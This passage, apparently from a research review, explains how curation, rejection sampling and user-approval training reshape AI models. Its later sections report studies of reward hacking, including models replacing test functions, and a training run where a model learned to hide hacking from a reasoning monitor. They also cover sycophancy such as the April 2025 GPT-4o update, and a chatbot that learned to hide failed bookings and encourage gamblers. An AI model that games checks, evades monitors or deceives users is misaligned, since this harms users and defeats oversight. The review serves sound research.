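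This protection fails if both groups have weak preferences. At 1.25 to 1, the second group's choices can't offset the first group's, and detailed answers slowly disappear. Falahati and colleagues proved that both kinds of output survive if each group makes a large enough share of the choices. The share a group needs is larger when its own preferences also reward the other group's favourites more. The result also requires that outputs outside both groups' favourites keep becoming rarer. The stronger the groups' preferences for their own favourites, the closer the final mix comes to q.

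They tested this on CIFAR-10, measuring variety by entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. Entropy ended at 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences, and 1.69 with five. When one of two preferences guided 30% of choices, entropy ended at 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference. When it guided 40%, entropy ended at 0.79.

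In a language test, GPT-2 was trained on answers chosen for two different target lengths, and its answers varied more in length when the targets were further apart. Disagreement among users can therefore preserve variety without original data, provided the developer counts each group's choices in proportion to its size. If the developer kept only the answers most users preferred, the majority's taste would again act as a single preference.

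Some curators may also be malicious. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied the case where a company recruits people to make misleading choices on a competitor's platform. The update has the same form, with genuine users as one group and malicious users as the other. The model still moves towards what genuine users want if the outputs that malicious users reward also tend to be ones that genuine users like, but this is no longer guaranteed if the two groups' rewards are negatively correlated.

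For example, suppose 80% of choices come from genuine users, who favour brief answers by 1.5 to 1, and 20% come from malicious users, who favour detailed ones by 9 to 1. Brief answers settle at 50% of the model's outputs instead of rising to 100%. A small group can have this much influence because its choices are far more consistent than everyone else's.

In Wei and Zhang's experiments, simulated users preferred the CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, starting with airplanes. Curating images by these preferences led the model to produce more and more airplanes. When an attacker reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the preference comparisons, the model produced mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing a random 20% did less harm, although the results varied widely between runs. The same kind of targeted attack worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

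Adding real photographs moved the share of each class back towards the original mix, but not towards the one users preferred. Real data can therefore limit the damage from malicious curation without restoring the benefits of honest curation. Wei and Zhang also warn that a filter for suspicious choices could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups, since unusual tastes can resemble attacks.

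### When models learn from each other

Developers also train models on outputs from other developers' models. With a single model, more curation always moves the outputs further towards what people prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that more curation can fail to do this when two models train on each other's outputs.

Suppose people choose vivid captions for pictures, and the vivid captions happen to be less detailed. An image model trained on them makes plainer pictures, which lead the caption model to write duller captions. If curation directly adds one point of vividness and removes one point of detail, and each lost point of detail eventually lowers vividness by 1.5 points through the image model, captions end up half a point less vivid, even though people chose the vivid ones every time.

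Zhang and colleagues analysed the stable point of such a system, where retraining changes neither model. They proved that both models converge to a single stable point if a large enough share of the data is real. More curation then improves a model's alignment if its direct effect is closely enough aligned with what people want and the interaction between the models doesn't distort that effect too much. If the curated data push strongly in the wrong direction, more curation makes alignment worse.

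The researchers tested this with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one whose outputs were curated for warm colours and one whose outputs were curated for cool colours. Each model's training data began as half real photographs and half curated outputs. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm model's data, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. The added images made the warm model's outputs warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above that share, they made its outputs less warm, because more of the added images reflected the preference for cool colours.

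This experiment used deliberately conflicting preferences. In a second experiment, two small language models, one for summarising long articles and the other for paraphrasing short texts, trained only on each other's data. Each improved on the other's kind of text, but their scores on their own tasks barely changed. Whether curation backfires between commercial models would depend on how much they learn from one another and how far their users' preferences differ, and the study measured neither.

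### When preferences follow the model

People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output, much as exposure changed users' interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulations of recommenders. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, combined this effect with curation. They describe each output by a list of features and users' current preferences by a list of weights w. The better an output's features match the weights, the higher its reward. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the model's new outputs:

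wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · (average features of the new outputs).

If people's preferences stay fixed, the model ends up producing whatever they liked most at the start. If their preferences change, almost any output can become dominant. Wei and colleagues proved that if an output has features unlike any other's, starts out common enough and already matches users' preferences closely enough, the model eventually produces only that output, and users' preferences come to match it exactly. Users are then getting what they want, so we cannot tell from their satisfaction that a different starting point would have led them to want something else.

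In a 20-round experiment on CIFAR-10, a simulated user who initially preferred airplanes drove their share from about 10% to over 95%, and one who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. When 90% of the training data were real photographs, all ten classes stayed close to equal with either starting preference. The experiment demonstrates lock-in but provides little evidence about the effect of changing preferences, since a fixed preference for airplanes would also have led to airplanes. Varying β mainly changed how quickly the preferences moved.

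The researchers also proved that with enough reference data, the model and the preferences reach the same end state wherever they start. The proof's condition is much stricter than the experiments suggest is necessary. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, it would allow less than one part in ten billion of the training data to be synthetic, but the system was already stable with 10%.

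The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, assuming that real photographs of these classes cost much more than photographs of airplanes or cars. When half the training data were real photographs spread evenly over the ten classes, all four fell below 8%. Raising the real share to 80% kept them above 8% but cost 65,600 units per round. A reference set designed to favour the rarer classes met the goal with about 33% real data and cost 44,043 units per round.

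## What does a model learn if only its successful attempts are kept?

In mathematics and programming, developers can select outputs automatically, by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests, instead of asking people which outputs they prefer. *Rejection sampling* means generating several attempts at each problem and training only on those that pass the check. This takes little effort, removes most wrong answers, and lets a model produce its own worked solutions where human-written ones are scarce.

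Within a single problem, the filter favours correct attempts over incorrect ones, as the developer intends. As a side effect, it also favours easy problems over hard ones, because the model solves them more often. Suppose the model makes four attempts at every problem and succeeds 90% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones. On average, the filter keeps 3.6 solutions to each easy problem and 0.2 to each hard one. If the two kinds of problem are equally common at the start, hard ones supply about 5% of the kept solutions. Each hard problem has an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of appearing at all.

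Making more attempts only partly helps. With 64 attempts per problem, 96% of the hard problems have at least one solution in the kept data, but solutions to easy problems still outnumber solutions to hard ones by 18 to 1 unless the developer limits how many are kept per problem.

Retraining can then raise or lower the success rates. If practice on easy problems teaches skills that carry over to hard ones, and success on hard problems rises to 10%, then 34% of the hard problems appear in the next round. If the model instead gets worse at what it no longer practises, and success on hard problems falls to 4%, only 15% of them appear.

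### How much of the hard material disappears

Real datasets show the same skew. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a collection of solutions that other researchers had built by rejection sampling from MATH, a set of competition problems graded into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems in MATH but accounted for only 10.5% of the collected solutions, and more than half of its problems had no solution in the collection. Most of these missing problems could have been solved if the developers had kept trying, since models specialised in mathematics could eventually produce a correct answer to more than 99% of a sample of MATH test problems.

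In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters over four rounds, first on human-written solutions and then on the models' own correct attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the models solved between 53% and 80% of the training problems at least once. The models' data contained fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and more predictable wording than the human-written data. The researchers call this loss of rare and difficult cases *tail narrowing*.

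Training on the models' own solutions did little to improve accuracy on new problems from the same sources. Compared with training on the human solutions alone, it raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for the strongest model and lowered it by 3.1 points for Mistral-7B. For the other two models, accuracy changed by about half a point. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models did worse than if they had never trained on their own solutions.

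Ding and colleagues then added a human-written solution for every problem on which all the attempts had failed, and accuracy improved whatever the number of attempts. This is good evidence that the models' accuracy had been limited by the absence of those problems. However, some of the gain may have come from the quality of the human solutions rather than the difficulty of the problems.

### Getting the hard problems back

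One remedy is to make more attempts at the problems the model fails. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that, in one example, makes two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and a hundred more at those that remain. A problem the model solves 5% of the time then has a 99.7% chance of appearing in the data and takes about 65 attempts on average. A problem it solves 0.1% of the time still has only an 11% chance of appearing.

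Hints take less compute than extra attempts. Ding and colleagues compared extra attempts with several kinds of help, such as showing the model the whole human solution or only its opening steps. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, with accuracy averaged over test problems from the three training sources.

| Training data | Attempts generated | Training problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
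| Human solutions only | None | n/a | 21.0% |
| Eight attempts per problem | 240,000 | 52.6% | 21.5% |
| Up to 128 extra attempts on hard problems | 1,670,000 | 80.7% | 23.8% |
| Whole solution as a hint on hard problems | 340,000 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| Opening steps as a hint on hard problems | 380,000 | 82.0% | 25.9% |

Showing the model the opening steps of a solution gave the best accuracy, with less than a quarter of the attempts that brute force needed. Showing it the whole solution produced correct attempts at almost every problem but improved accuracy less. Models that had seen the full solution tended to skip steps when they wrote their own, so the kept attempts covered the hard problems but explained them less well. A developer who tracked only the share of problems solved would have chosen to show the whole solution, even though showing the opening steps gave better accuracy.

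Rejection sampling also discards the information in failed attempts. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined repeated attempts by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that the model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Harder problems usually produced a wider range of wrong answers. On some problems, though, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which suggests a specific misunderstanding. A dataset of successes leaves out such mistakes, which would be among the most useful things for a developer to know about.

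### When the successes become alike

The filter can also narrow the range of methods a model uses on a single problem. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. If these success rates stay the same and each new version uses the methods in the same proportions as the kept attempts, the odds of using the better method grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, as they did for brief answers in the curated chatbot. After five rounds the model uses it 88% of the time. This is harmless if the better method works everywhere, but the model may do worse on a harder problem that only the other method can solve.

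Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that models retrained on their own outputs improved on benchmarks, but their answers became less varied and they coped less well with unfamiliar kinds of problem. They named this *self-improvement reversal*. The usual score, which is the chance that a single attempt is right, can hide these losses. If a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, and a retrained version always solves the first and never the second, the score rises from 40% to 50%. Given ten attempts at each problem, however, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one would still solve only the first.

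Learning from failures as well as successes does not necessarily prevent this. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with the same kind of automatic check. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With four attempts per problem, that would happen 81.5% of the time for the hard problems in the first example.

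In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO and four related methods. Accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. To explain this, they define a *strategy* as a group of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. On mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched recognisably different ways of solving them.

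Huang and colleagues proved two results that together predict the drop. First, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training that continues to succeed will, with high probability, lead the model to use a single strategy for each problem almost every time. Second, a model needs some minimum variety of strategies to stay accurate across many different problems.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in RLHF, does not always stop a model from concentrating on one strategy. One group of researchers proved that this still happens if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough, relative to the strength of the penalty. In their remedy, a second model suggests several methods for each training problem, and an added term in the training objective keeps any one method from being favored over the others. The largest accuracy gains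 they measured were 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer keeps any solution that reaches it, including lucky guesses and solutions whose errors cancel out. A correct answer is therefore the weakest evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems, which are the ones developers work to recover. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. If the model reasons soundly in 90% of its attempts at a problem, about 0.6% of the kept solutions are flawed. If it reasons soundly in only 1% of its attempts, 83% of them are flawed.

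Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could let through poor reasoning of this kind. Such reasoning may explain one odd result. Raising the limit on extra attempts from 64 to 128 let every model solve more of its training problems. But on new problems from MATH, the hardest of the three sources, accuracy fell from 14.4% to 9.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 33.1% to 25.8% for DeepSeek-Math 7B. The other two models' accuracy barely changed. Solutions found only after a hundred failures may often be correct by luck, although the researchers did not test this.

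### Honest answers that taught cheating

The kept data can contain something harmful even when the check on the answer is perfect. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a test or rating in a way its designers did not intend. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When the instructions encouraged hacking, the model hacked in 28% of its answers.

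The researchers then removed every hack. They had a language model judge the answers, then checked them by hand and caught two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples with honest solutions. They deleted the instructions that had encouraged hacking, trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model hacked significantly more often than before the training. When they trained it on its honest answers with the instructions left in, it hacked less often.

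The effect was large. Training on honest answers without the instructions produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the instructions. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because a model that sees hacks only alongside instructions to hack may learn to follow instructions rather than to hack.

When other models were trained on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before the training. The honest answers apparently influenced those two models more than anything else in the data did. In every model, however, training without the instructions led to more hacking than training with them.

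Azarbal and colleagues' main explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning written before each answer. The filter examined the solutions, but the reasoning still showed the influence of the deleted instructions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered working around the faulty test and then solved the problem properly. Training on such an example makes the honest answer more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to consider a workaround, which it may then use on the next problem. Most of the examples looked innocent, though, and in a random sample of ten, the researchers found two clearly suspicious and one borderline.

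The other explanation is that the text carried traces that no reader could see. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such traces in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained only on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden message that any reader could learn to decode. A filter that judges each record by its content, such as a veto model that removes conversations it classifies as harmful, cannot remove such a trait because no single record displays it.

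The results for other models suggest that hidden traces are not the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the examples, but training other models on them also led to more hacking when the instructions were removed than when they were left in. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so hidden traces may have added to it there. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate the two explanations. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it.

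A third possibility, similar to the loss of hard cases, is that the filter mostly removes problems that are easy to hack. The model would then see talk of hacking mainly on problems where hacking was never tempting, and would never see an example of turning down a tempting hack. The researchers reduced this risk by sampling ten answers per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where hacks were common.

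The experiment covered one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, in which nobody had to judge whether an answer was a hack. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume data are safe just because every final answer in them is honest.

### When removing the hacks works

Filtering did much better in a setting where nobody had encouraged the model to hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) describes an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earns rewards for solving programming problems but can replace the function that tests its answers. It almost never did this at first, but after 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it hacked in about 79% of its answers to new problems.

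The researchers then dropped from the training data every attempt that a detector flagged as a hack. With a perfectly accurate detector, the final hacking rate was 0.9%, and the model solved more problems than one trained in an environment with no loophole. Filtering on outcomes can therefore remove nearly all of a bad behaviour without harming the skill the developer wants.

The little hacking that remained probably has a cause similar to the one Azarbal and colleagues proposed. Some attempts replaced the test function but also solved the problem correctly, so they did not count as hacks and passed the filter. These attempts became more common during training, and outright hacks then slowly increased too. Giving hacks a negative reward instead of filtering them out kept the hacking rate near zero.

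Screening was more fragile when the detector made mistakes. When the detector was a language model that was right only about half the time during training, hacking took over in two of three runs. One reason is that the same detector protects less well as hacks become more common. If it catches 90% of hacks and flags nothing else, and 10 of 100 attempts are hacks, then hacks make up about 1% of the kept data. If 80 of the 100 are hacks, they make up about 29%. In one failed run, the screen was removing more than half of all attempts, so the hacks it missed had a growing influence on the remaining data.

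Penalties worked better than filters when the detector was weak, but they reduced programming skill slightly more, because a false alarm penalizes a good solution that a filter would only discard. Each method had only a few runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the comparison is a rough guide at best.

Penalties also carry a risk. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* notes that training against a detector could teach a model to evade it. Google found evidence of something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where a penalty for hacking reached the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated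 with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. The model would have hacked more often while its reasoning gave readers less warning. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

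Google penalized attempts that discussed hacking rather than dropping them, so its result does not show what a filter would have done. A filter would still select in the same direction, because the only hacks left in the training data would be ones the model had not discussed. Azarbal and colleagues' result seems to be a reason to remove suspicious reasoning along with dishonest answers, but doing so could make the remaining hacks harder to find.

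## What does a chatbot learn when user approval decides what it trains on?

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or how to word an apology, have no answer that a program can check. For these, a developer can use the ratings people give as they chat, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the product is meant to serve rather than from paid annotators following a rulebook. They also filter the training data, because conversations that nobody rates drop out and training then favours whatever the users who gave ratings approved of.

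### Who rates, and what they rate

Users rarely rate a chatbot's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated 0.6% of their interactions, spread over 2% of their conversations. A language model that analyzed their messages detected signs of frustration in about 7% of interactions and signs of satisfaction in about 1%. The developers therefore left most of the frustrating interactions unrated.

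How often users give feedback varies a lot between products. Users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to an earlier research chatbot liked between 3.4% and 4.0% of its messages (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of ChatGPT users. Among those who explained why they had given no feedback, 35% didn't know they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest.

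Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat on a warm note. This uneven use skews the data, whereas a low rate spread evenly across all kinds of reply would only make it noisier. Suppose a chatbot sends 90,000 practical replies and 10,000 goodbyes, and users put a heart on 0.05% of the practical replies and 0.55% of the goodbyes. The overall rate is 0.1%, the same as at Meta, but goodbyes make up 10% of all replies and 55% of those that got a heart.

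There are fewer good measurements of how much users who rate responses differ from those who don't. A chatbot could serve most of its users badly without any change in its ratings, because most of them don't rate it.

A user's approval also doesn't always mean that a reply helped. Nam and colleagues point out that users can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased by a plausible one with a subtle mistake. People usually rate a reply before they find out whether the advice worked. When paid workers reviewed ratings from the *BlenderBot 3* website, they disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes, though their opinions don't prove that a reply helped, either.

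### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on this signal. They built a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the prediction had (none, moderate or aggressive). They also trained all three on separate scores for helpfulness and safety from models fitted to expert judgements. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without the prediction, and the aggressive version got 28% more.

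Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The replies became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", as one would expect if people use hearts to say goodbye. The gain in hearts is small in absolute terms. If the starting rate was 0.1%, an increase of 28% means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, which is little evidence about the 99,872 replies that still get none.

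The reward model also penalised refusals, even appropriate ones, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples from its training data, but this barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety score to counteract their effect.

One reason to choose hearts was their association with continued use, which was stronger than that of thumbs-up ratings. Among new users, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is a correlation, however, and people can return to a product that does them no good.

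### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

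OpenAI first blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

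OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge it. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Similarly, researchers in the toxicity studies used Perspective API both to filter text and to grade it.

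By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model. It also added sycophancy tests to its release review and allowed problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials looked good. The company promised to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases.

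The episode is strong evidence that ordinary release checks can miss sycophancy in a very widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account describes a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, before users' approval of the sycophantic replies could be used to train the next model, so nobody learned what effect that would have had.

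### Simulated users who approve of harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that isolated the effect of ratings over many rounds of training. In each round, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated Llama's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the model to make thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, then started the next round with the new version.

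They chose four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What the user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistant: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Hearing nothing about an error | To say the booking succeeded, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the plan |
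| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something risky | The good experience that follows if they try it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Political questions: the user hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases, except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it began giving harmful replies, which then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In early experiments, the researchers trained only on the best-rated conversations. Similar behavior emerged, though more slowly and less reliably, so training only on what users approve of can be enough to produce the effect.

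Not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so the researchers also tested the therapy setting with populations in which most users rewarded honest advice and only some could be swayed into approving of harmful answers. Each conversation came with notes about the user, which described those who could be swayed as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

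A chatbot can earn the best ratings available by giving harmful replies only to users who approve of them, because those replies don't lower its ratings from anyone else. Selecting conversations by rating can also overrepresent a small group of users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give top marks to harmful encouragement, and a developer keeps the 62 best-rated conversations. If those include one from each of the 20 users, 2% of the users supply 32% of the approved examples.

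The model could also learn to target users who could be swayed when the notes didn't describe a weakness. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for those who could be swayed and blue for the others. The model learned to use it, and the harmful behaviour appeared even faster. When both kinds of user opened with identical information, the model could tell them apart only by how they responded, and it made more mistakes. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and in 20% of the others.

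### What a veto model removes

An obvious remedy is to discard harmful conversations whatever their rating. Williams and colleagues gave this job to a veto model, GPT-4o mini, and tried four designs:

- **Plain veto.** The veto model answered a general yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- **Constitution.** It answered the same kind of question with a written set of principles to apply.
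- **Five-point scale.** It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- **Negative training.** The researchers used the plain veto but trained the chatbot against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them.

Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design was clearly the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative training did not add up when the two were combined. With a veto, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Changing the user's mind still let it avoid the bad rating that came with admitting an error.

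The veto model could have caught this, because it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. A user would also have discovered a false booking eventually, whereas a user talked out of a trip might never learn why.

In the therapy and political settings, the veto model recognised harm more reliably, and the conversations it let through were far less harmful than the chatbot's average output. But the chatbot could still learn to give harmful replies from the remaining borderline cases, much as a model in the reward-hacking experiment learned to cheat from programs that didn't cheat.

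The researchers also mixed standard safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

### Why standard tests barely moved

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models public tests that a developer might use before a release. Two measured sycophancy, checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. The third was RealToxicityPrompts, the set of sentence openings scored with Perspective API. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When only 2% of therapy users could be swayed, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety examples to training made some models score better on the tests without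 making them safer in the therapy conversations.

A quiz question doesn't prompt the behaviour because nothing in it suggests that the person asking is a dependent user who wants permission to gamble. The researchers found the harm when they examined conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

Averages over real conversations can also hide topics on which sycophancy is more common. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures come from an automatic classifier and don't show whether user ratings contributed to the behaviour.

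The main weakness of the experiments is that no real person took part. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. An eighth of all conversations counted as rated, which is far more feedback than real users give. The study shows that training on approval can teach a model to single out a few users and that a filter can push it towards subtler methods. It can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

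### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a working product. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards. It trained new versions partly on conversations with recent ones. Meta aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight released versions did so in week-long randomised tests.

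The researchers used two measures of engagement, neither of which measures whether people are better off. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. Depth can rise just because light users leave. If five people send 20 messages each and five send 2, the average is 11, but if the second five stop, it becomes 20. Breadth would fall in that case, so it helps to report both.

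Nie and colleagues had planned for ratings to be unreliable. Their main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies, and they used signals from ordinary users only as a supplement. When they studied models that predict those signals, they found several biases:

- People often skipped rating an early question that clarified what they wanted and rated the final answer instead, so the models favoured long answers over useful questions.
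- Thumbs-up ratings tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict a rating from the activity without judging the reply.
- The predictions relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

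The team concluded that continued chats and thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. It used predictions of these signals only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples. User approval therefore still affected what the chatbot trained on, but had less influence.

Version 12 showed that even the main reward could go wrong. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's reply above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team took the gap between the two reward models as a sign that training had exploited errors in one of them. It then set a rule that a new version should win no more than 65% of such comparisons, and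 ideally about 60%. The next three versions followed the rule, and engagement improved again. These results are encouraging but don't establish that 65% is the right limit for other products.

Some biases came from the choice of conversations rather than the ratings. The team first looked for difficult prompts by picking those whose replies scored lowest. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, so this selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Choosing prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score was more reliable. As safeguards, the team also limited any one character to 3% of the conversations and checked whether selected replies differed from rejected ones in length or emoji use.

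The chatbot's earlier output also affected training through the conversation history, and correcting the reward alone didn't remove this feedback loop. In one experiment, all emojis were hidden from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated those in earlier turns of the conversations it was continuing.

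However, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older ones, increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Violations of a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15.

The model got worse at other skills. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the general-purpose Llama model it was built from. Version 7 came before the public launch, so these losses reflect training for engaging conversation in general rather than the ratings of the wider public.

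### When audiences choose different models

When several companies compete, each model learns from the people who chose it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied whether this could make models politically different. The process can sustain itself only if people with different politics choose different models, their feedback changes those models, and the changes affect which model people choose next.

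A companion experiment with 1,884 Americans provides direct evidence that politics influences which chatbot people choose. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

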